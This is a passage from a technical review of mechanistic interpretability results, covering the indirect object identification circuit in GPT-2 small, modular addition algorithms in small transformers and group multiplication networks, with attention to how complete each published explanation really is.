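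In the published results, the network is wrong on 39% of strings when the labels are shuffled, and those errors account for almost all of the 4.30 loss. The average penalty for an error is therefore about 11, equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of roughly 1 in 60,000. A few such confident errors can outweigh many correct answers, whereas the constant guess never incurs a penalty above 1.35.

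The author suggested a fairer comparison, in which researchers would fit a simple correction to the scrubbed network's output:

corrected log-odds = a × original log-odds + b

They would choose the two numbers a and b to minimise the loss on the dataset. A small a makes every prediction less confident, and b shifts them all towards one answer. The author expected the corrected output to do much better than the constant guess, but did not report a test. The corrected output is guaranteed to do at least as well as the constant guess on the data used to fit it, because setting a to zero turns it into a constant guess. A test would need to measure how much better it does.

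In the combined experiment, the scrubbed network was right on 82% of strings, whereas always answering "unbalanced" is right on 74%. Keeping only the network's yes-or-no answers and assigning each one 82% confidence would give a loss of about 0.47. That is better than the constant guess, and would recover about 18% of the loss if the constant guess were the reference. A correction that also used the network's degree of confidence might do better. So the author was right that the scrubbed network retains information about the answer, although 18% is much less than 72%. Higher accuracy doesn't show that the mechanism is right either, because many features of these strings correlate with being balanced.

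Tao Lin, who replied to the comment, was a co-author of the parenthesis results, and Chan and colleagues credited Lin with writing the software for the research. In *All of Tao Lin's Comments + Replies*, Lin did not object to evaluations in which a model does worse than a rock, but thought nobody else should be expected to care about such numbers "without very extensive justification". Lin said this justification should include adversarial tests.

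A later method penalises confident errors less heavily. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, replace a component's activation with the constant that gives the lowest expected loss, instead of a value from another input. Applied to the parenthesis network's final output, their method would give every string a 26% chance of being balanced, so the loss with nothing explained would be 0.573 instead of 4.30.

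## Indirect object identification: a circuit that kept 87% of performance and failed a completeness test

The induction and parentheses experiments used tiny networks. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) attempted a similar explanation of GPT-2 small, a working language model. They studied how it predicts the right name at the end of a sentence, and attributed this ability to 26 of its 144 attention heads. The circuit formed by these heads kept 87% of the model's performance, but it failed the hardest part of the researchers' own completeness test.

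### The task and the proposed algorithm

Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of "gave", so the task is called indirect object identification. The test sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. In every sentence the subject's name appears twice and the indirect object's name once.

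The model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The researchers measured performance as

logit difference = logit of "Mary" − logit of "John"

The average over 100,000 sentences was 3.56, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as likely as "John". The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. This measure compares only the two names, so it doesn't cover how the model works out that a name should come next.

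The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Find all the names in the sentence so far: Mary, John, John.
2. Discard any name that appears more than once, here John.
3. Output the name that is left.

Wang and colleagues sorted the 26 heads into seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal the repetition |
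| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that copy to detect the same repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the last word, read the signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
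| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over if the name movers stop working |

To find these heads, the researchers worked backwards from the output. They replaced one head's output along one route with its activation from a sentence containing three unrelated names, then measured how much the logit difference changed. They found the name movers first, then the heads that influence the name movers, and so on towards the input.

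Some steps in the circuit have good evidence. When the researchers passed a name through a name mover's weights, that name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition heads send signals that indicate the repeated name and its position. When the researchers reversed both signals, the logit difference changed from 3.55 to −3.16, which put "John" ahead of "Mary" by almost as much as it had been behind. Other steps are less clear. The induction heads pass on a position here instead of predicting the next token, and the researchers did not investigate how.

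### Three criteria for a good circuit

Let F(C) be the average logit difference when the circuit C runs normally and mean ablation replaces all the other heads. F(M) is the average for the whole model. The faithfulness criterion requires a small gap between them:

|F(M) − F(C)|

The circuit scored 3.10, 0.46 less than the model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the model's performance. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections between heads instead of whole heads, they got a median well above 100% for the same circuit.

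A circuit can have a small gap and still leave out components that the model uses. Wang and colleagues imagined a model with two identical sub-circuits, C₁ and C₂, joined by an OR, so that the model succeeds if either one works. A researcher who finds only C₁ will measure perfect faithfulness, because C₁ can do the whole task alone, but will have missed half of the mechanism.

The completeness criterion exposes this by removing the same parts from the circuit and from the model. For any set K of parts in the circuit,

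incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

A complete circuit has low incompleteness for every possible K. Suppose the imaginary model scores 3 when at least one sub-circuit works and 0 when neither does. C₁ alone also scores 3, so its faithfulness gap is zero. But if K is all of C₁, removing K leaves nothing in the circuit, which scores 0, while the model still has C₂ and scores 3. The incompleteness is therefore 3.

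Minimality guards against the opposite mistake of including parts that do nothing. For every part v, there must be some set K of other parts for which this difference is large:

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

The set K matters because of redundancy. If the circuit contains both C₁ and C₂, removing part of C₁ has no effect unless C₂ is also removed.

All 26 heads passed the minimality test, but the threshold was low, since the researchers counted any effect of at least 1% of the model's logit difference. Two of the backup heads only changed the score from 0.45 to 0.41, and only after the researchers removed other heads that write names. In the runs for this test, the intact circuit scored 2.62, or 74% of the model's score, instead of 3.10.

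### The completeness results

The circuit's 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets K, too many to test, so the researchers sampled them in three ways. Random sets and whole groups, such as all the S-inhibition heads, gave small discrepancies, so the circuit looked complete on these two tests.

They then used a greedy search to find sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the model differ most. They removed one head at a time, each time choosing from ten random candidates the one whose removal most increased the discrepancy. The search found sets with a discrepancy of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. This figure matches the faithfulness score only by coincidence. The circuit and the model could therefore match closely when intact, yet differ by nearly the whole effect under study after losing the same few heads.

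The search did not reveal what the circuit lacks. One of the sets combines a negative name mover, an induction head and both previous-token heads, and the others are similarly mixed. Wang and colleagues could not interpret the sets and left that for future work.

A discrepancy of 3.09 is too large to dismiss as noise. The greedy search is arguably too harsh, because it picks the most damaging of many removals, and a network with several heads missing is in a state that never occurs in normal use. A circuit could fail in that state and still describe normal operation well. But the test is meant to find routes that don't show up in normal operation.

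The researchers also tested a cruder circuit of 13 heads, with no negative or backup name movers and fewer induction and duplicate-token heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, making it more faithful than the full circuit by that measure. One likely reason is that its omissions partly cancel. Negative name movers lower the score, while the other missing heads mostly raise it. Removing both negative name movers from the full circuit raised its score from 2.62 to 4.07. Removing heads at random or in whole groups easily showed that the cruder circuit was incomplete, because the model kept much more of its performance than the circuit did. The greedy search found similarly large discrepancies for both circuits.

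### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any name movers. When they ablated all three name movers at once, they were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%. After the ablation, heads that had previously contributed little wrote the correct name, and one of the negative name movers began to support it.

The researchers added eight of these heads to the circuit, using a cut-off they called arbitrary. Four behave much like the name movers, two attend equally to both names, and the other two attend mainly to "John". The researchers suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, had made the model robust to missing parts, but did not test this.

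The backup heads create the OR problem in a real model by masking how much of the name-copying the name movers normally do. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) attribute incompleteness to such OR gates, which they say standard circuit-finding methods often detect only in part.

Even with eight backup heads, the circuit may not compensate as well as the model does. In the minimality test, the circuit scored 2.11 without its name movers, whereas a 5% loss would leave the model at about 3.4. These figures come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the results of removing whole groups may be less reassuring than they seemed.

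Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same kind of compensation in several families of models on ordinary text. They compared each head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with how much that logit fell when they ablated the head. If a head contributes 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. They found this self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the rest of the network overcompensated, and the model did better without the head.

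Layer normalisation, which divides the running sum by a measure of its size, may have caused 30% of the self-repair. Removing a head tends to shrink the sum, so the network divides by a smaller number and amplifies whatever remains. This part of the effect needs no backup head, so listing more heads would not explain it.

### Parts that the test left running

Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads. They left the MLP layers, normalisation steps and embeddings intact in every circuit test, so the 87% score is for the 26 heads together with all 12 MLP layers. They focused on heads because the task depends on moving information between positions.

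Wang and colleagues did check the MLP layers separately. Removing one layer at a time did little harm, except for the first layer, whose removal gave the wrong name the higher logit. But removing all the MLP layers after the first lowered the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, so the later layers are necessary as a group. They have no role in the circuit, and the paper lists their effect among the things left unexplained.

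### Errors that the circuit doesn't reproduce

The 26 heads explain the model's correct answers much better than its mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared the circuit's choice between the two names in each sentence with the model's. Under mean ablation, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. In the other 84.8% of errors, the circuit chose the correct name.

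The circuit's faithfulness in the same experiment was 0.956, on a scale where 0 is the score with everything ablated and 1 is the full model's score. GPT-2 small rarely makes mistakes on this task, so they barely affect an average over all sentences. Its errors also tend to have small margins, so any small disturbance might reverse them. Zhang and colleagues allowed for this by comparing errors with correct answers that had equally small margins, and the circuit still matched the correct answers better.

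They then looked for the missing causes by adding heads back at particular positions in the sentence, with 63 additions in the final version. On 26,000 new sentences, including 225 that the model got wrong, this version reproduced 75.1% of the errors, compared with 14.2% for the original circuit. Agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. Similar random additions did less well, as did biasing the output towards the subject's name. The original circuit had therefore left out heads that help to determine what the model does but contribute little to its average success.

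Some errors depend on words that have no role in the three-step algorithm. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found that GPT-2 small failed on 93.3% of sentences in which someone gives "the keys", but on 7.5% of sentences with other objects. They counted any output except the correct name as a failure, which is stricter than comparing two names.

### How later work describes the circuit

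Wang and colleagues were open about the test results. They write in the abstract that the three criteria "also point to remaining gaps in our understanding", and in the introduction that the circuit completes "the bulk of this task" but "fails to pass the most challenging tests".

Some later summaries are less careful. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, says researchers managed to "causally describe the full circuit". *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) refers to "the circuit that implements the task". A caption in the 2022 paper also says the circuit "implements" the task, so that wording has some basis, but the greedy search does not support calling the circuit "full".

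There is probably also more than one circuit to find. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, cite *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) for the finding that several circuits with few parts in common can support the same task.

### Other versions of the task

Wang and colleagues used their explanation to design sentences that should cause errors. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. They inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the share of wrong choices rose from 0.7% to 23%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the share was 0.4%. The prediction was right, but the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis did not cover.

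*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that the original circuit outperforms the full model on sentences of this kind. The circuit lets only the second "John" send information to the duplicate-token heads, so it doesn't detect that "Mary" is repeated too. Adding ten connections from the second "Mary" brought the circuit closest to the model's behaviour, with a faithfulness of 0.77. The model reuses all the original heads for these sentences, so here the circuit had the right components but too few connections.

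Rai and colleagues tested transfer more broadly. They wrote seven versions of the task, including passive sentences, sentences with three people, and sentences with labels such as "Person X" in place of names. For each version, they used an algorithm introduced in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) to estimate the importance of every connection in the model, and kept the top 5% as a new circuit.

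They then paired versions that differed in one respect and tested each version's circuit on the other. They counted a transfer as failed if the imported circuit was less faithful than the version's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

| Model | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 4 | 1 |
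| Total | 3 | 14 | 4 |

When letter labels replaced names, the circuits did not transfer in either direction in any of the three models. In GPT-2 small, the names circuit scored 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letters circuit. The letters circuit scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the names circuit. Of all the connections in either circuit, 30% were in both, compared with 58% for circuits found on two halves of the same version. A slower method that ablates each connection directly also gave large drops in both directions.

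The one-way failures are weaker evidence of different mechanisms. The seven GPT-2 circuits scored only between 0.52 and 0.85 on their own versions, so the test compares partial explanations. On four of the other six versions, the circuit for sentences that mention the subject first beat that version's own circuit. Some failures may therefore mean that the algorithm found a poor circuit, and none is a direct test of the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues chose by hand.

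Rai and colleagues also showed that one faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms. In GPT-2 small, a circuit for continuing repeated sequences scored −0.47 on the names task, worse than ablating everything, and the circuit for names scored 0.24 on sequences. But a single circuit found using an equal mixture of both tasks scored 0.63 on each. Someone who saw only that score couldn't tell that the circuit combined two mechanisms.

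The original names task may contain such a mixture. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence by identifying which earlier components made each head attend where it did. The circuits in GPT-2 small clustered by whether "Mary" or "John" came first, and heads received different signals in different clusters. Miller and colleagues had found that the 26-head circuit was consistently more faithful on sentences that begin with the subject, whereas the 87% figure averages over both orders.

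## Modular addition: a "fully" reverse-engineered network with one layer left unexplained

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied small networks that do modular addition, and stated in their abstract that they "fully reverse engineer the algorithm learned by these networks". But they described only what goes into the MLP layer and what comes out, not how the layer turns one into the other. Their formulas do match the network's outputs closely, and substituting them for the network's own activations often improves its predictions. By contrast, scrubbing or ablation showed that the induction, parentheses and names explanations failed to reproduce part of what their networks did.

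### The task and the algorithm

Addition modulo a number works like adding hours on a clock, where the count starts again after 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda and colleagues used the prime number 113 instead of 12. Their main network, a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and an MLP layer of 512 neurons, reads two numbers and an equals sign and predicts the sum. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs, but it took around 10,000 passes through the data to learn to add pairs it had never seen. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking, and Nanda and colleagues set out to explain it.

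The algorithm they found has three steps:

1. The network turns each number into an angle. The number a becomes the angle wa, where w is a fixed multiple of 360°/113, and the network represents this angle by its cosine and sine.
2. The attention and MLP layers add the two angles, using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

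3. The final weights score every possible answer c by how close its angle is to the sum:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

The identities work for any modulus, including the 12 hours of an ordinary clock. Each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° (cosine 0.5, sine −0.866) and 3 is at 90° (cosine 0, sine 1). The first identity gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866, and the second gives −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°, the position of 1 o'clock. In the third step, the answer 1 scores 0.866² + 0.5² = 1, the answer 2 scores 0.866, and the answer 7, opposite 1 on the clock, scores −1.

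With 113 numbers on a circle, the best wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. If the step angle w is 14 × 360°/113, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. To separate them, the network adds up the scores from several circles with different step angles. On a circle with a step of 35 × 360°/113, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its total over the two circles is close to zero, while the right answer's total is 2. The main network used five circles, whose steps were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 360°/113.

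### The evidence for it

Nanda and colleagues first checked how well the formulas fit. A weighted sum of the five cosines in step 3 explained 95% of the variance in the network's outputs over all inputs and answers. The algorithm also predicts ten directions in the MLP layer's activations, one for the cosine and one for the sine of a + b at each frequency. The predicted cosine or sine explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance along each direction.

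The researchers then replaced parts of the network with what the algorithm predicts. In some of these tests, called ablations in Fourier space, they wrote the table of outputs for all pairs of inputs as a sum of waves and deleted the waves that the algorithm doesn't use.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 433 neurons replaced with fitted formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Only the ten predicted directions kept | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
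| Only waves at the five frequencies kept | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Outputs replaced with the sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The ten predicted directions removed | 5.27 |

Removing the ten directions made the network perform worse than guessing uniformly among the 113 answers, which gives a loss of about 4.73. If that were the reference loss, the loss recovered in every other row of the table would be 100% to five decimal places.

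Four more networks with different random starting weights each settled on three or four frequencies and gave the same pattern of results. Nanda and colleagues also varied the modulus, the amount of training data and the number of layers. They concluded that every network that learned to generalise under weight decay, a penalty on large weights, used some version of the algorithm. The fit was looser in some of these networks, with the cosines explaining between 63.9% and 99.0% of the variance in their outputs.

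### The missing step

Step 2 requires the network to multiply cosines and sines, but nothing in an MLP layer multiplies two inputs. Each neuron adds up its inputs with fixed weights, then applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The output weights then combine the neurons' outputs into another weighted sum. It isn't obvious how 512 of these clipped sums produce a product of cosines.

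Attention can multiply because a head's attention weights depend on the input and scale the values the head copies. Nanda and colleagues found two heads that do roughly this, but only at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two heads strengthen the signal at all five frequencies without multiplying. By this account, the MLP layer has to produce the products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42.

For the MLP layer, the researchers recorded each neuron's activation on every pair of inputs and fitted a formula to it. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula made of cosines, sines and their products at a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. This describes what the neurons compute, but the researchers didn't derive it from the weights or show why clipping a sum at zero would produce it. In the terms used earlier for explanations that leave black boxes, the account is missing specificity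 but almost no accuracy. The ablations could not reveal this gap because they tested whether the layer's outputs have the predicted form, and the outputs do.

The abstract's claim is defensible on a narrow reading because it is about the algorithm, not every component that implements it. The paper's closing discussion of limitations covers the manual effort and the difficulty of scaling to larger models but doesn't mention the MLP layer.

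### A second algorithm

A few months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can solve the same problem in another way. They named the algorithm above the "clock" and the new one the "pizza". They trained a network with constant attention, so its heads always gave both numbers equal weight and could not multiply. It still learned to add perfectly, modulo 59, using the pizza algorithm.

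This network also places the two numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. For 10 and 3 on the ordinary clock, the midpoint lies inside the circle in the direction of 15°, which is half of 30°, the angle of the right answer. The MLP layer therefore has to double the angle. Zhong and colleagues pointed out that absolute values can do this approximately:

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

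ReLU neurons can easily compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The approximation is rough (at 15° it gives 0.71 instead of 0.87), and the trained networks combined more terms than this.

The pizza algorithm has a weakness that the clock doesn't. Its score for an answer is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. When the two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle, the midpoint is at the centre and has no direction. On an ordinary clock, 9 + 3 and 10 + 4 both have their midpoint at the centre, even though their answers differ. An odd modulus has no exact opposites, but numbers that are nearly opposite are still difficult. The network compensates by using several circles. When the researchers kept only one, accuracy fell to 32.8%.

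This weakness also helped to tell the algorithms apart. On each isolated circle of the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the outputs and the clock formula about 75%. The researchers also defined a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when the right answer's score depends less on the distance between the inputs. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for a standard one. As the amount of attention increased between these two extremes, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at higher amounts.

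The clock and pizza algorithms together still don't explain everything these networks learn. Of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy on held-out pairs, only 34% met Zhong and colleagues' criterion for arranging the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for future work to analyze.

They examined the MLP layer more closely than the 2023 clock analysis had. For one related network without attention, they printed the weights of the 44 neurons serving a single circle, fed in points from around the circle, and found that the combined output closely followed a cosine of twice the angle. This calculation confirms that the weights double the angle, but it doesn't explain why. A table of the layer's outputs for all 3,481 pairs of inputs would establish the same thing.

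### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) gave an explanation of the doubling in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*. They wrote that in modular addition models "the MLP layer is treated as a black box", and they held that listing all of the layer's inputs and outputs would amount to no understanding of it. Their main model was a constant-attention network with 512 neurons for addition modulo 59.

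They found three regularities in its weights. Each neuron works mainly at one frequency, for both its input and its output. Each neuron also has an input phase φ, an angle that determines which midpoints it responds to most strongly, and its output phase is almost exactly 2φ. Finally, the phases of the neurons at a given frequency are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Leaving aside the scaling factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, neuron i therefore adds the following to the score of answer c:

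widthᵢ × ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)] × cos(wc + 2φᵢ)

The last two factors give the height of a curve at the point φᵢ, and the neuron's weights set the width. Each neuron contributes the area of one rectangle, and adding up the rectangles estimates the area under the curve, much as students do when they first learn numerical integration. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral with an exact solution (angles here are in radians, where π is 180°):

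∫ from −π to π of ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The right-hand side is the score from step 3 of the clock algorithm, apart from the constant. Pairing an input phase of φ with an output phase of 2φ and summing over the whole circle doubles the angle, although no neuron doubles an angle or multiplies anything.

The estimate improves with more neurons. When a + b and c are both 0, the integral is ⅔, or about 0.667. Eight neurons with evenly spaced phases, starting at zero, give an estimate of 0.785, and sixteen give 0.693. The trained network has 512 neurons for four frequencies, an average of 128 per frequency, though the spacing of their phases is not perfectly even.

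### How accurate the integral account is

Yip and colleagues tested every input and found that the network's sums differed from the true integrals by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. They also proved upper limits on the error without running the layer on any input. This follows the idea behind compact proofs, which use an explanation of a network to prove a guarantee with less computation than testing every input. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so a rectangle's height can be wrong by at most twice the distance from its neuron's phase. Adding up these worst cases over the neurons, plus an allowance for output phases that are not exactly 2φ, gave limits of 48% to 70%.

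Assuming that the integral is zero gives an error of 100%, so any limit below that is informative. But the proved limits are roughly 11 to 16 times the actual errors, because the proof has to assume that none of the rectangles' errors cancel, when in practice many do. The researchers wrote that the limits were loose because "we don't completely understand numerical integration". They explained why the layer's output should be close to the integral, but not why it is as close as it is.

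They trained another 150 networks with different random starting points. Across all 151, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron, and 27 more had fewer than ten mismatched neurons. The researchers carried out the remaining checks on the 100:

- In 78 of them, the output phases were close to double the input phases at every frequency.
- In 54, the phases were spread roughly evenly by the researchers' criterion.
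- Of the 358 combinations of network and frequency, 295 (82%) had measured errors below 0.1. For these, the typical proved limit was 47% of the error from assuming a zero integral.

The integral therefore describes most of these networks, but about a third did not qualify for the error calculations.

Even in the main model, the integral accounts for only part of the computation. If the network used only the pizza algorithm, its outputs should follow the pizza formula, but the clock formula fitted them better, explaining 98% of the variance compared with 86%. Yip and colleagues wrote that this left their analysis to that point "importantly incomplete". They traced the discrepancy to a weaker signal in each neuron, usually at double its main frequency. This signal raises the right answer's score when the inputs are nearly opposite each other, which is when the pizza algorithm is weakest. It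 had been hard to see in the earlier comparison because Zhong and colleagues had isolated one circle at a time.

The proof also leaves out several smaller terms, including the neurons' constant offsets and the part of the signal that bypasses the MLP layer. It doesn't yet bound the error in the network's final scores.

### What this means for the original network

In the introduction to their 2024 paper, Yip and colleagues describe their work as opening "the final black box remaining in the modular addition models". Their experiments support a narrower claim, because they explained the MLP layer in a related architecture with constant attention and a smaller modulus. They did not test the integral on the original paper's network or on any network with learned attention.

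The difference matters because the integral requires the MLP layer to receive a simple average of the two numbers' positions. In the original network, the attention weights change with the input, and two heads already supply some products. Neurons at frequencies 35 and 52 therefore don't receive the inputs the integral requires. The result still shows that a ReLU layer can produce the required cosines from unmultiplied inputs, and that training often produces this solution. This is a plausible explanation for the original network's other three frequencies. Confirming it would require checking whether those neurons have evenly spread phases, with output phases double the input phases.

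### Clock and pizza as one scheme

Two papers from 2025 argue that clock and pizza networks are less different than they seemed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats both as versions of an "approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem". The original theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of equally spaced numbers, and only 10 is in both sets.

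A prime modulus has no smaller factors to supply exact remainders, so the networks use a looser version. Each neuron is active when the answer belongs to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle. Circles with different frequencies group the numbers differently, and the right answer is the one that fits all of them. The researchers proved that a number of random frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the rest. The trained clock, pizza and MLP-only networks followed this logarithmic pattern closely as the modulus increased.

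This account covers more networks than the earlier ones because it specifies less about each. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a general search procedure that programmers can implement in different ways, and they compare clock and pizza circuits to two of those implementations. It explains why several frequencies single out one answer, but it doesn't replace the integral as an explanation of how the MLP layer's neurons combine.

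*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), the second paper, makes a stronger claim that bears directly on the original architecture. It concludes that the clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the inputs to the MLP neurons in hundreds of networks for addition modulo 59. If attention had already added the angles, as in the clock algorithm, these inputs should form a circle. Instead they formed a filled disc, as the midpoints in the pizza algorithm do. This was true with both constant and learned attention, and also in a clock network published by Zhong and colleagues, where two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance. The neurons in the learned-attention networks were also most active when the two inputs were close together, which the 2023 work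 had treated as a sign of the pizza algorithm.

If they are right, the usual description of the clock algorithm is wrong about where the multiplication happens. That description comes mainly from Zhong and colleagues, who placed the multiplication in attention, whereas Nanda and colleagues had placed it in "the attention and MLP layers" together. In networks with learned attention, the MLP layer would then perform much the same function that the integral explains in pizza networks, so the unexplained layer would do more of the computation than the usual description suggests.

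Some caution is warranted because the disc describes the neurons' inputs, while the 2023 measurements that separated clock from pizza were of outputs. Two networks could process similar MLP inputs differently. The newer networks also had twice as many neurons as the original and much weaker weight decay. Learned and constant attention were very similar in the statistical comparison, but still detectably different. However, the main pizza model in the 2024 work had clock-like outputs, which shows that outputs alone are not a reliable guide to the mechanism.

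### The claim in later work

Modular addition is still described as a finished case despite these revisions. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) writes that the internal algorithm for modular addition "has been fully reverse-engineered" and credits the two 2023 papers. The references include McCracken and colleagues but not the work on numerical integration.

Nguyen studied multiplication modulo 113 in the same architecture as the original network. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so a network can multiply two numbers by adding their exponents. After reordering the numbers by exponent, Nguyen found the familiar pattern, with four main frequencies and 496 of the 512 neurons tuned to a single frequency. Nguyen writes that attention and the MLP layer together "approximately implement" the identities for adding angles but doesn't explain how the neurons do so, which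 leaves the same gap as in the explanation of addition.

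## Group multiplication: two published explanations that could not guarantee any accuracy

Addition modulo 113 is one of many tasks in which a network combines two elements of a mathematical group. In 2023 and 2024, two research teams studied the same small network on another of these tasks. They published rival explanations, and each team called its own complete. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues then tried to turn explanations of this network into proofs of its accuracy. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier work alone, and their own more detailed explanation gave a useful guarantee for only about half of the networks they trained.

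### The task

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements into another element of the set. Bracketing must not affect the result, one element must leave every element it is combined with unchanged, and every element must have an element that undoes it. The numbers on a clock form a group under addition. The rearrangements of five objects also form a group, called S5, where multiplying two elements means carrying out one rearrangement after the other. S5 has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 elements.

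Unlike in addition, the order matters. Suppose one rearrangement swaps the objects in places 1 and 2, and another swaps those in places 2 and 3. Doing the first and then the second moves the object in place 1 to place 3. Doing them in the opposite order moves it to place 2.

The network receives two rearrangements, x and y, and has to name the result of doing y first and then x. There are 14,400 possible pairs. It has a single layer of 128 neurons, and each input sends one number to each neuron:

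score of answer z = bias of z + sum over neurons of [output weight for z × ReLU(number from x + number from y)]

After training on a fraction of the pairs, these networks typically answer almost all of them correctly.

### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices, which are square grids of numbers:

1. The input weights turn each rearrangement into a matrix.
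2. The neurons multiply the two matrices, which gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement.
3. The output weights score each possible answer by combining this result with the reverse of the answer and adding up the diagonal of the resulting matrix.

The simplest matrices for this purpose are 5 × 5 grids of zeros and ones. Reversing the right answer returns all five objects to their original places. The number of ones on the diagonal is the number of objects back in place, so the right answer scores 5, and an answer with two objects the wrong way round scores 3. The main network used a more compact 4 × 4 version, which lowers every score by 1. It also used a single number, 1 or −1, to record whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. The clock algorithm for modular addition is a special case, because the matrix for a rotation consists of cosines and sines.

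Scores of this form explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's outputs. When the researchers replaced the relevant neuron activations with the entries of the product matrix, the loss fell by 70%. They wrote in their abstract that they could "completely characterize the family of circuits and features" that networks learn on such tasks. But they did not explain how ReLU neurons multiply 4 × 4 matrices. In the main group of neurons, only 11.3% of the variance matched the product, while about 77% matched the two inputs separately and 12.1% matched nothing in the algorithm. The researchers suggested that the remainder was a side effect of multiplying with ReLU, and found that removing it did no harm.

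Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the single number that records whether a rearrangement is even or odd. Instead, they noticed that the number a neuron receives from each input takes only a few distinct values, which depend on the input's coset. A smaller group inside a larger one divides it into equal-sized blocks called cosets. For example, the 120 rearrangements form five blocks of 24, according to where they move the object in place 5.

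One of their examples is a neuron that tests whether the object in place 5 ends up in place 1. It receives these numbers:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
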